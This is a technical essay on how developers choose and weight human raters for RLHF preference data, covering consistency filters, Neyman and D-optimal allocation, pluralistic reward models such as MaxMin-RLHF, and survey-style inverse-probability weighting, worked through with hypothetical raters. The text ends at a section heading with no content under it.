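Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for about 11 percent of requests, not the 18.6 percent that Ghafouri and colleagues give as their headline result. They repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted a score of 50 as the dividing line. According to the appendix, verdicts flipped on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11 percent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent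 half. The published figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, which combines two different filters. The paper also doesn't compare filtering by consistency with dropping half the raters at random, which would flip some close verdicts as well.

Even 11 percent matters to a developer, because the choice of reliability filter partly determines how strict the system will be. Before removing anyone, the developer can compare the average answers of the people the filter would remove with those of the people it would keep.

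The filter did not clearly target any demographic group. The researchers tried to predict the ratio from 14 characteristics of the raters, including race, gender, age, education, income and politics. None had a statistically significant effect, and the coefficients for age and education were close to zero. Differences between themes accounted for about 51 percent of the remaining variation in how consistent raters appeared, compared with about 11 percent for differences between people.

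This study doesn't support the claim that filtering on consistency removes demographic groups. But the analysis covered only 97 people and used the flawed ratio, so it doesn't rule out that effect in other projects. A filter can also remove a viewpoint held by people scattered across all backgrounds, and lenient views on harm may be an example.

The analysis did not include first language or familiarity with the topic, and there appears to be no direct evidence on how either affects the stability of raters' preferences. If Tom's answers change because he is reading in a second language, a cutoff would exclude him for a problem that a translation could fix. A developer can check for this by comparing how often raters in each language group give the same answer when asked the same question again.

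### What to do with an unstable answer

The obvious check is to ask the same question again. If Tom reports his real preference 80 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 90 percent of the time. But if he has no preference, repeating the question won't reveal one. Repeats also take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that they can make annotators careless, distracted or tired, which adds errors. A developer can find some contradictions without repeating questions by checking whether a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

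If many people waver on the same question, the question may be unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing broad words like "helpful" with specific qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and giving examples. But a more specific question can exclude the very thing people disagree about. Asking which answer better protects the patient's independence would probably get steady responses from everyone, Noor included, but it would leave out her reason for preferring B. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* goes further and tests ways to get people to express preferences in the form a chosen model assumes. The aim is not to change what people want, but a developer who adopts the approach should check that minority raters can still express what they want in that form.

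Raters with no preference need a way to say so. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it, and note that adding "don't know" to surveys changes the results dramatically. But some raters will use it to skip hard questions, and hesitant people may be undercounted. Suppose Noor's group is 10 of 100 raters. If four of them and nine of the other 90 decline to answer, her group's share of the answers falls from 10 to 7 percent. The option also doesn't remove all instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could answer "about the same" and still repeated only 68 percent of their choices.

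When an unstable answer remains, the developer can give it less weight without discounting everything else that person says. Ghafouri and colleagues describe weighting by annotator as well as by item, but their results favor caution about judging whole people, because consistency varied so much between themes. Tom may waver about families but be steady about whether an explanation is clear. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise dropped answers rather than people, keeping only the "much better" judgments for its reward model because the "slightly better" ones were less stable.

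That choice shows the method's drawback, since it left only 291 of 673 clear preferences. Slight preferences tend to come from close comparisons between good answers, where feedback has the most influence on what a chatbot says. Discounting them gives more weight to people who feel strongly. It may also be unnecessary, because the Bradley–Terry model can represent a weak preference as a small gap between two scores, provided the developer keeps all the raters' answers. Discounting is hardest to defend where raters hold authority. Giving people time to discuss the question first may help them settle on a view.

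## Who is chosen when groups may want different things

Repeating questions can show that Noor's preferences are stable, but a reward model with one set of scores for everyone still can't represent them. Giving her group its own scores solves that problem. It also changes whom the software asks, because an answer that adds almost nothing to an estimate of everyone's shared preferences may be the best available evidence about one group's preferences.

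### Dividing 100 questions between two groups

Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the population and group B makes up 20 percent. The developer can ask 100 questions, each to a single rater, who scores on a numerical scale how far a chatbot should involve families in medical decisions. The standard deviation, or spread, of scores is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, either because group B's members differ more or because they answer less consistently. The developer knows both spreads and wants to estimate averages.

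| What the developer wants | Questions for group B | Standard error for group A | Standard error for group B | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average that everyone supposedly shares | 0 | 0.10 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Each group's share of the population | 20 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| The most precise population average (Neyman allocation) | 33 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
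| A D-optimal design with separate group averages | 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Equal precision for both groups | 80 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The Fisher information in one score is 1 divided by the squared spread, so a score from group A, with a spread of 1, carries 1 unit, and a score from group B, with a spread of 2, carries a quarter of a unit. If there is only one average to estimate, asking only group A gives the most information. Selection with one shared reward function likewise favors the group that answers more consistently on close calls.

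Giving group B its 20 questions would not fix this on its own, because software that weights answers by their precision would count each answer from group B as a quarter of an answer from group A. If the true averages are 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the population average is 0.2, but the weighted estimate would be about 0.06.

Neyman allocation is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) credits his 1934 work with the rule for experiments, which divides subjects between groups in proportion to each group's spread. In a survey, the best division also depends on each group's share of the population. The squared standard error of the population average is 0.64/n_A + 0.16/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of questions for each group. It is smallest when each group's number of questions is proportional to its population share times its spread, which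 is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Group B therefore gets a third of the questions, although its answers count for only 20 percent of the final average.

The D-optimal design maximizes the product of the two precisions, n_A × n_B/4. Group B's larger spread divides that product by four however the questions are divided between the groups, so the best split is 50–50. The groups' sizes don't enter the calculation.

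Equal precision requires the number of questions to be proportional to the squared spread, which is four times as large in group B. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025) derive a formula that covers this rule and several milder ones in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*. It divides questions in proportion to the spread raised to the power 2p/(p + 1), where a higher p puts more emphasis on the least precise estimate. At p = 1, the formula minimizes the sum of the two squared standard errors and gives group B 67 questions. As p grows, group B's number approaches 80. Aznag and colleagues call the p = 1 case Neyman's rule, but it treats the two groups as equally important whatever their size, so it gives group B twice as many questions as the population version does.

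These rules also change how much work each person does. A member of group B answers twice as many questions as a member of group A under Neyman allocation, four times as many under the D-optimal design and sixteen times as many under equal precision.

Noor's group is a tenth of the population and, unlike group B, as steady as everyone else. Neyman allocation would give it 10 questions, the same as its population share, while the D-optimal design and equal precision would both give it 50. However, it gets 50 only because there are two groups. A D-optimal design divides its questions equally among the groups the developer defines. If the developer splits the majority into three age bands and gives each its own average, Noor's group drops from 50 questions to 25, even though no one's preferences have changed.

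### How a varied group loses its questions

Software that maximizes information gain starts with a guess about each group's average and a prior variance, which measures how far off the guess might be. If both groups have the same prior variance v, and the averages follow normal distributions, the total information gain is:

½ ln(1 + v × n_A) + ½ ln(1 + v × n_B/4)

The total information is largest when the next question would be equally informative for either group, which happens when n_A − n_B = 3/v. With a prior variance v of 0.1, group A gets 30 more questions than group B, so group B gets 35. With 0.04, the difference is 75 and group B gets 12.5. With 0.02, the difference would have to be 150, more than the budget, so group B gets none.

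A prior variance of 0.02 means that each average is already expected to lie within about 0.14 of the initial guess, so a single score from a group with a spread of 2 adds little information. Even the first question to group B would add less than the hundredth question to group A. With a larger budget, group B gets its first question after group A's 150th, and with 1,000 questions in total it would get 425.

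Once a small group has its own parameters, its size doesn't put it at a disadvantage, but a varied group can be asked no questions when the budget is tight. Neyman allocation, by contrast, asks varied groups more often.

Part of that contrast comes from the starting guess rather than the aim. Neyman's rule assumes that the developer starts out knowing nothing about the averages. If a developer who wants the best population average also starts with a prior variance of 0.1, group B's allocation falls from 33 questions to 10, and at 0.04 it falls to zero. The designer should therefore check where the starting guess came from. If the software bases its guess for group B on the majority's answers and treats it as reliable, it will skip the questions that could prove the guess wrong.

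Developers usually don't know in advance how much each group's answers vary, either. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* describes collecting data in stages and moving later questions toward whichever group has varied more so far. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) examines whether this is worthwhile when the early estimates are rough. In the example there is little to gain, because Neyman allocation with 100 questions is as precise as proportional allocation with 111, so a long pilot study could take more work than it saves.

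Aznag and colleagues propose Variance-UCB, which takes the highest spread that is plausible for each group given its answers so far. It raises this to the power in their formula, divides by the number of answers the group has given, and asks the group with the largest result. A group with few answers has a wide range of plausible spreads, so the software asks it again, which is the reverse of the loop that can shut out a consistent minority.

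### A rater who resembles nobody

None of these rules helps Ilse, because she doesn't belong to a group that could have its own average. Whether the software asks her depends on whose preferences it includes when it measures uncertainty.

Suppose the software adds up how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about every user. The population has 1,000 people, of whom 899 hold the majority's preferences, 100 hold Noor's, and one is Ilse. If an answer removes 0.05 bits of uncertainty about each person who shares the rater's preferences, a majority rater's answer removes about 45 bits in total, Noor's removes 5, and Ilse's removes 0.05. The software asks Noor once it has learned most of what it can about the majority. It asks Ilse last, even if one answer would remove a whole bit of uncertainty about her, because her answers don't help predict anyone else's preferences.

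The opposite happens if the software picks the rater whose own answers are hardest to predict. Ilse is then among the first people it asks, provided its initial predictions about her are uncertain and aren't based on the majority's answers. It also needs few answers to learn her preferences, because her choices follow a simple pattern. Tom causes more trouble under this rule, because his random choices never become predictable and the software keeps asking him. It can avoid this by counting only the uncertainty that his answers would reduce.

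Skipping Ilse does almost no harm to other users if a single chatbot will give everybody the same answers, but if the chatbot adapts to each user, she needs to give her own feedback more than anyone else does.

*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model estimates how much each candidate question would reduce uncertainty, summed over everyone in the group. A second model then places people near one another if it predicts they will answer alike, and divides them into one cluster for each person the budget allows the software to ask. The software asks the person at the center of each cluster, predicts everyone else's answers, and adds those predictions to their records before choosing the next question.

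The system therefore chooses questions by information gain and people by clustering. Ilse will be asked only if she gets a cluster to herself, which becomes less likely as the budget shrinks. Otherwise the software fills in her answers from people who resemble her in age, education and other recorded traits, so her record contains opinions she never gave.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three opinion datasets. In one, a survey of American voters, asking a tenth of the people each round gave predictions 17 percent more accurate than the best alternative after one question, and 13 percent more accurate after four. Much of the improvement came from filling in missing answers. The comparison that isolates the choice of people is between asking the chosen respondents and asking nobody, so it doesn't show how much better the chosen respondents are than a random sample.

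Their results for hard-to-predict people bear more directly on Ilse. When the software asked a tenth of the people each round, it correctly predicted 49 percent of everyone's answers but only 32 percent for the twentieth of people who were hardest to predict. When it asked half the people, the figures were 51 and 56 percent. The hardest group overtook the average partly because the researchers defined it as the people whose predictions improve most when the software sees their real answers. Still, asking only a tenth of the people left predictions for this group far less accurate than for everyone else, and the overall average barely showed it.

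### Choosing annotators to capture disagreement

Researchers began choosing text annotators for their differences a few years earlier. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a classifier with a separate output for each annotator, so it could predict who would call a post hateful. They used 1,120 tweets about Brexit, all labeled by the same six people, and 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 people.

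One of their rules picks the combination of text and annotator about which the classifier is least certain. This rule would pick Ilse and would repeatedly pick Tom. It worked well on the Gab posts but not on the tweets. Another rule combines the predictions for all annotators, selects the text with the most uncertain combined prediction, and has everyone available label it. Wang and Plank recommend this second rule because it did well on both datasets, but it doesn't choose among annotators.

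A related rule, based on how much the predicted votes vary, reached 94 percent of the classifier's score with all the labels after about 30 percent of the labeling. The separate outputs were also much better than a single output at showing which texts people would disagree about. Wang and Plank report how well the classifier predicted individuals' labels on average, but not how well it predicted the labels of those who disagreed most often.

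*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* added that measure the following year. It compared random selection with three rules that select for variety, and reported results for the tenth of annotators for whom the classifier performed worst. The differences were clearest on DICES, a dataset in which 172 people judged whether a chatbot's replies in 990 conversations were safe. The table gives the distance between the predicted answers and people's answers when the software chose the conversations at random, with zero being a perfect match.

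| Rule | Whom the software asks | Distance from the overall mix of answers | Distance for the worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anyone available | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | The person who has most often given the rarest answer | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity | The person whose past items least resemble this one | 0.103 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | The person who least resembles the other annotators | 0.142 | 0.370 |

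Only the last rule made a clear difference to the worst-served people, and it made the overall predictions worse. It may have made that difference by exaggerating disagreement. By the end, the answers it collected matched the true level of disagreement on 17 percent of the conversations, compared with 64 percent under random selection. A classifier that predicts a split on every conversation will always be fairly close to the dissenters. On a second measure, based on whether the classifier's top prediction matches each person's answer, the worst-served tenth scored 16.9 out of 100 under this rule and 16.7 under random selection.

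Choosing people at random saved about as many labels as choosing them by diversity rules. Random selection needed 37 percent fewer labels than using the whole dataset, and the diversity rules needed 30 to 38 percent fewer. The gain over ordinary active learning came mostly from collecting one label at a time instead of asking everyone about each conversation.

The other two datasets covered moral values in tweets and hate speech in comments, with only three or four labels per text. The label-minority rule raised the worst-served tenth's score on moral values from 37.7 to 42.3 when the software also chose uncertain texts. That tenth scored zero on dehumanizing language under every method. The researchers conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool, and warn that it can be too sensitive to very small minorities or to noise. The representation-diversity rule would tend to find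 Ilse, but it can't distinguish her from someone clicking carelessly. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues for separating real differences of opinion from errors throughout the process, including when choosing annotators.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating how each demographic group rates a set of texts. A language model first rates every text. A second model uses the human ratings collected so far to estimate which groups the language model misjudges most, and the software asks more people from those groups. It then weights the ratings to correct for people's unequal chances of being asked.

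Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with 200 human ratings at a time. For politeness, the method collected an average of 12.2 ratings from people over 50, compared with 9.2 under random selection, and the error in that group's estimate fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. For offensiveness, the group's average number of ratings rose from 21.6 to 25.8 and the error fell from 5.6 to 5.2 points. Estimates for younger groups got worse, and the error averaged over three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points for politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 for offensiveness. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help particular groups, not as a general improvement.

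The method doesn't reliably favor small groups, however. On offensiveness, it collected an average of 6.8 ratings from Black annotators, compared with 9.0 under random selection. When the language model misjudges a group, the method also can't distinguish a lack of knowledge about the group from disagreement among its members. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that it will therefore collect too many ratings from varied groups that are already well represented. Where the method favors marginalized groups, their members do more of the work, and the researchers say developers should tell them so and pay them accordingly.

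### What training does with each group's preferences

Learning group B's preferences helps its members only if the developer uses those preferences when training the chatbot. Suppose the software has learned both groups' preferences perfectly and is comparing two answers about a medical decision.

| Answer | Score for group A (80%) | Score for group B (20%) | Population average | Score for the worse-off group |
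|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Mention families | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

Training on the average favors "decide alone", so asking group B all those questions hasn't changed the result. Training that protects the worse-off group favors "mention families". Averaging can also protect group B if its members feel strongly enough. If "decide alone" scored −3 for them, its average would drop to 1.8 and it would lose to "mention families".

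*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a chatbot trained on one shared reward model must fall short of what a group with different preferences wants. The minimum shortfall is proportional to 1 minus the group's share, so, other things being equal, it is four times as large for a group of 20 percent as for a group of 80 percent. In a test with movie reviews, most simulated people wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model trained on the shared reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

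MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group and then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. It can also find the groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting each model to its raters, and repeating both steps.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object that comparisons can't show which group is worst off. Raters' choices depend only on the differences between scores, so group B's scores could both be 10 points higher without changing any choice. Group A would then be worse off with either answer, and the rule would switch to "decide alone". The average ranks the two answers the same way whatever constant the software adds to a group's scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that only averages, weighted or not, have this property, and they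 see weighting each person equally as the natural choice.

That choice also has a weakness. Xing showed that comparisons can't separate the size of a reward gap from the rater's consistency. A group that chooses half as consistently will appear to care half as much, so the average will give its preferences half the influence. Noor's group would keep its influence, but people who answer less consistently because they are reading in a second language would lose some of theirs.

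Averaging also requires records of who gave which answer. If a fifth of all choices go to "mention families", a fifth of the people may always prefer it, or everyone may choose it a fifth of the time. The average scores differ between these cases, but the anonymous data would be the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous data is enough to determine the order of the average scores. Knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough for a rough correction.

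A developer who has an answer from every type of user to every comparison can learn the right average. But Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on these answers has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute and storage.

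The researchers tested the direct method on three simulated types of user: one preferred long conversations, one short and one medium-length. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and the trained chatbot's from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To build the data, the researchers kept drawing new choices from the three types until all three agreed, which a developer could hardly do with real people.

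### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF has a more practical problem, which is that each group's reward model learns only from that group's answers. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated MaxMin-RLHF's movie-review test with smaller minorities. When the minority supplied less than about 20 percent of the data, its reward model was poor and the chatbot served it badly, even though the training aimed to help whichever group was worst off.

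In their alternative, one layer of the reward model learns general features of good answers from everyone, and each group needs only a few weights of its own to set how much each feature matters. The table gives the minority's average score in two simulated tasks. With perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, that score would have been 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for math.

| Minority's share of the data | Movie reviews, MaxMin | Movie reviews, SharedRep | Math tutoring, MaxMin | Math tutoring, SharedRep |
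|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most where the minority was small. In math tutoring, MaxMin did better than SharedRep once the minority reached 15 percent. SharedRep's scores fell slightly as the minority's share grew, which suggests that its shared layer was too simple for what this minority wanted. The tasks also suited the method, because the researchers gave each minority something in common with the majority. In the review task, for example, both groups valued short reviews to some extent. Noor has plenty in common with most raters, who also want accurate medical advice, but Ilse has less in common with them.

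Choosing raters differently would address the shortage of data more directly. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the pool, random selection gives its members about 50 of 1,000 comparisons. A D-optimal design with separate parameters for two groups would give them around 500 if both groups were equally consistent. That would cut the standard errors of the minority's estimated preferences by about two-thirds. Nobody appears to have tested D-optimal selection with separate group parameters.

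Both methods can also favor the wrong group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the worst-off group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over the possible answers. A group of raters like Tom, whose choices show no clear preference, could fit that description. Training would then prioritize satisfying people whose answers were mostly noise over satisfying Noor's group.

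### Finding the groups

So far, the developer has known which group each person belongs to. In practice, demographic categories are the easiest to use, but people within them disagree widely. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. On average, men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. But agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

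If a tenth of the people in every age band and ethnic group shared Noor's view, each demographic group would have the same average preferences, and a separate reward model for each group would learn the majority's view. No group would look worse off, so MaxMin-RLHF would have no group to prioritize. Asking every group the same number of questions would not reveal their view either.

Sorting people by their answers can find a group like Noor's, but the software needs answers to discover the groups and needs the groups to decide whom to ask. Before anyone has answered, Ding and colleagues' system can place people only by their demographic traits. Raters also have to answer enough questions to reveal a pattern. Each person in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five answers, which is too few to place someone who disagrees with the majority on one subject. And software that sorts everyone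 into a fixed number of groups will put Ilse in a group whose reward model describes her badly.

The usual solution is to choose people at random for the first part of the budget, then let the software choose the rest. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, the length of the random stage made little difference as long as it used less than half the budget. But they knew the two groups in advance. A developer who has to discover Noor's group would do better to give everyone in the first stage some of the same questions, including several about families, because people who never answer the same questions are hard to compare.

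## Adding sampling rules from survey research

A random first stage can reveal a group like Noor's, but the software may stop asking members of that group once it starts choosing raters by information gain. Survey researchers often question some people at higher rates than others and still describe the whole population accurately. They give every member a known chance of selection above zero, then weight the answers to correct for the unequal chances. A developer can apply the same rules when choosing raters by information gain.

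### Naming the population and checking the pool

The developer first has to state whose preferences the reward model should represent. For a medical chatbot, that might be every adult in the country or only the patients who will use it. Suppose 10 percent of adults and 20 percent of patients share Noor's view. A pool in which 15 percent share it would overrepresent the view if the target is all adults and underrepresent it if the target is patients. In a keynote talk, the survey methodologist Eckman (2025) listed the choice of population as an open research question. Statistics alone can't settle it, because the answer depends on the raters' role. Coyne notes that technical reports often omit the reasons for such choices.

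The next step is to compare the pool with that population on traits that might affect answers. For example, *Decoding Alignment* reports that about 80 percent of the raters behind Anthropic's 2022 dataset were 45 or younger, a share that a developer could compare with census figures. The developer should also compare people who took the work with people who declined it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), researchers invited 3,187 people who had completed one of their surveys to a paid annotation task a week later, and 1,230 (39 percent) completed it.

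Weights can correct for a group that is too small in the pool, but not for a missing group or for differences between willing and unwilling members of the same group. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025) weighted a survey of more than 18,000 people to match outside data, but warned that the loyal audience of the software company JetBrains may have been more willing to respond.

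### Setting strata

The developer then divides the population into strata, subgroups from which it samples a set number of people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 language models. It used 22 strata based on country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

Dividing people by every available characteristic soon leaves too few in each stratum. Five characteristics with three categories each produce 243 combinations, so a project with 1,000 answers would average about four per combination. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset built from an international survey of values, used only sex, age and education within each country, because these explained real differences in people's values and were practical to use. It then simulated samples of 50 to 500 people to see how large a sample had to be to match the population.

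Strata can be based on opinions as well as demographics. A developer could ask everyone at recruitment how much families should take part in medical decisions, and use the answers to form strata. That would put Noor in a stratum with people who share her view, whatever their age or ethnicity. The developer would need an outside survey with the same question to know how large that stratum is in the population.

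The simplest rule is to give each stratum a share of the questions equal to its share of the population. Neyman allocation would instead give more questions to strata whose answers vary more. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) describes a compromise for small groups, in which each stratum's share of the questions is proportional to the square root of its population share. Under this rule, if Noor's group is 10 percent of the population and everyone else forms one stratum, her group would get 25 percent of the questions.

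### Why the choice has to be partly random

The standard correction for unequal chances is Horvitz–Thompson weighting, published in 1952, which divides each answer by the person's inclusion probability. If Noor has a one-in-four chance of being asked, her answer counts four times. Over many repetitions, she would answer a quarter of the time and count four times each time, so on average she would count once, like everyone else.

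If the software always asks the top-scoring rater, everyone else has zero probability of being asked. There would then be no answer from Noor to weight, and the formula would have to divide by zero. The developer could give extra weight to someone who resembles her, but would only be guessing that the two agree. The software therefore has to choose partly at random, so that a low score makes Noor less likely to be asked without ruling her out.

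Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, explain the same problem for software that chooses which examples to label. Active learning selects unusual examples more often, so the average error on the chosen examples is a biased estimate of the average error on all of them. Weighting the chosen examples can't account for examples the software would never choose. Of the 15 highly cited papers they reviewed on active learning for images, only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

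They suggest two ways to make a selection rule partly random. The software can make a fixed share of its picks at random and use its usual rule for the rest. Or it can convert scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring choices are more likely but none is impossible.

The weights also need an adjustment, because software that never repeats an example draws from a shrinking pool. Let N be the number of examples in the pool, M the number the software will choose in total, m the position of this choice in the sequence, and q the probability the software gave it at that step. The weight is:

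1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If every remaining example is equally likely to be drawn, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. Suppose the software will choose 100 of 1,000 examples, and the first one it draws had a quarter of the chance it would have had if all were equally likely. Its weight is 3.7, slightly below the 4 that dividing 1 by a quarter would give. If the software eventually labels the whole pool, every weight is 1.

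In a feedback project, each "example" would be a rater paired with a comparison. The software has to record the probability q when it makes each choice, because the probabilities change as the model learns.

### What a minimum share costs

In the earlier example, a consistent 20 percent minority of the pool disagrees with the majority on some questions. Suppose selection by information gain never picks a minority rater, so the developer has the software draw a quarter of its raters at random. The minority then supplies 20 percent of those random draws, or 5 percent of all the answers.

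Out of 1,000 answers, 50 come from the minority and 950 from the majority. To restore the population shares of 20 and 80 percent, each minority answer gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each majority answer gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. On a disputed question, support for the minority's view is 14 percent before weighting and 26 percent after. Asking everyone equally would also have shown 26 percent.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

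1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²) ≈ 679

The 1,000 weighted answers are therefore about as informative about the whole population as 679 equally weighted ones. Weighting does not make the estimate for the minority more precise, because that estimate still depends on 50 answers. If half of the minority prefers B, the standard error of that share is 7.1 percentage points. It would be 3.5 points with 200 answers from the minority.

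The table compares different random shares with a quota that reserves 200 answers for the minority. Its last column is based on the earlier estimate that a majority rater's answer appears 11 times as informative on a close call, and on the assumption that all majority raters are equally informative.

| Selection rule | Minority answers | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Standard error within the minority | Information lost, by the software's estimate |
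|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top scorer | 0 | None possible | No valid estimate | No estimate | 0% |
| 10% random | 20 | 10 | 377 | 11.2 points | 2% |
| 25% random | 50 | 4 | 679 | 7.1 points | 5% |
| 50% random | 100 | 2 | 900 | 5.0 points | 9% |
| Quota of 200 | 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 18% |

Most of the quota's apparent loss of information arises because the software counts the minority's disagreement as error. A developer who gave each group its own scores would lose far less.

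Making the random share very small does more harm than good. *PAIR* (2026), which studies how to sample an AI model's own attempts at problems, describes the same trade-off. Very low minimum probabilities keep the estimates valid in theory but drastically reduce the effective sample size, while high ones make the selection almost uniform.

### When the effective sample size is smaller still

Applying the weights of 4 and 0.84 to whole groups assumes that the majority raters the software favors answer like those it passes over. Weighting by each person's chance of being picked avoids that assumption, but can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose there are 100 raters, and for each question the software picks one favorite 75 percent of the time and draws from the whole pool otherwise. The favorite has a 75.25 percent chance and everyone else has a 0.25 percent chance. The favorite's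 answers then get a weight of 0.013 and all others get 4, so the effective sample size falls to about 253.

The developer would in effect be discarding the answers that the software chose. The developer would waste much less by having the software spread its choices over many raters, with each rater's chance of being chosen rising gently with their score.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 minority answers come from 50 people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies a standard correction for clustered answers to raters who work for the same vendor or in the same region. If each cluster has m answers and the correlation within clusters is r, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. The same formula covers repeated answers from one person. If ten minority raters give five answers each and the correlation is 0.5, the 50 answers count as about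 17, and the standard error rises from 7.1 to 12 points. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Limiting the number of answers per person reduces this loss of precision, whatever the correlation is.

Some developers may want to cap large weights so that a few answers can't dominate. Capping the minority's weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size from 679 to 927, but it would also lower the estimated support for the minority's view on disputed questions from 26 to 19 percent. Because a cap partly restores the bias that the weights were meant to remove, developers should report results with and without it.

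### Quotas and random draws

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, recall that statisticians have used "representative" in several senses. It can mean that the sample is a miniature of the population, as with a quota sample, or that nothing has favored some people over others, as with a probability sample. A developer who fills a quota of 200 minority answers with the first volunteers gets the right proportions but doesn't give everyone a known chance of being selected.

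Using information gain to choose raters within the quota creates a different problem. Suppose some minority raters disagree with the majority on 30 percent of questions and others on only 10 percent. By the earlier calculation, the first group matches the model's predictions 66 percent of the time and the second group 82 percent. On a close call, a rater from the second group looks about five times as informative. The software would therefore fill the minority's places with the people who differ least from the majority, even though the project's records would show a balanced sample.

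To prevent this, the software should draw some people at random within each stratum. A lottery with quotas draws everyone that way. Quotas don't remove the need to weight responses by other characteristics. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey in Switzerland, set quotas for age, gender and language region, then used weights that also covered education and political orientation.

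### Using predictions as well as answers

Horvitz–Thompson weighting uses only the answers that people gave. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) adds a model's predictions for everyone else. The software is more likely to ask people whose answers the model predicts with less confidence, and it uses their weighted answers to correct the predictions.

Suppose Noor would pick B, but the model gives that only a 10 percent chance, and the software has a 25 percent chance of asking her. If it doesn't ask her, it records 0.1. If it does, it records 0.1 + (1 − 0.1)/0.25 = 3.7. On average it records 0.25 × 3.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 1, which is the correct value despite the bad prediction.

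The method becomes unstable when the model is confident but wrong. If Noor had only a 1 percent chance of being asked, her one answer would count as about 90. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show this instability in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. When they trained the predictor on little data, choosing people by uncertainty gave a smaller effective sample size than choosing them at random. To fix this, they estimate the size of the model's errors and mix in enough random selection to limit their effect. They prove that the mixture is at least as precise as either method alone if the error estimates are good and the sample is large, and on the survey data it was more precise than both.

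Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses similar weighting to plan how many human ratings a project needs. If a language model's ratings account for 70 percent of the variation in human ratings, 2,000 machine ratings and 65 human ones give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. In another example, the model's ratings account for 80 percent of the variation for one type of item and 30 percent for another. With 500 items of each type, the cheapest plan is to collect 33 human ratings for the first type and 61 for the second.

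Kim's strata are types of item, but the reasoning also applies to groups of people. If a language model predicts the majority's answers better than those of Noor's group, the rule assigns more questions to her group. The developer has to measure the model's accuracy separately for each group, because a pooled figure would mostly reflect its accuracy on the majority.

None of these corrections fixes careless answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that this kind of weighted estimate is unbiased only if people's labels are accurate. If Tom chooses at random and has a weight of 4, each of his random choices counts four times.

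### Whether to use the weights in training

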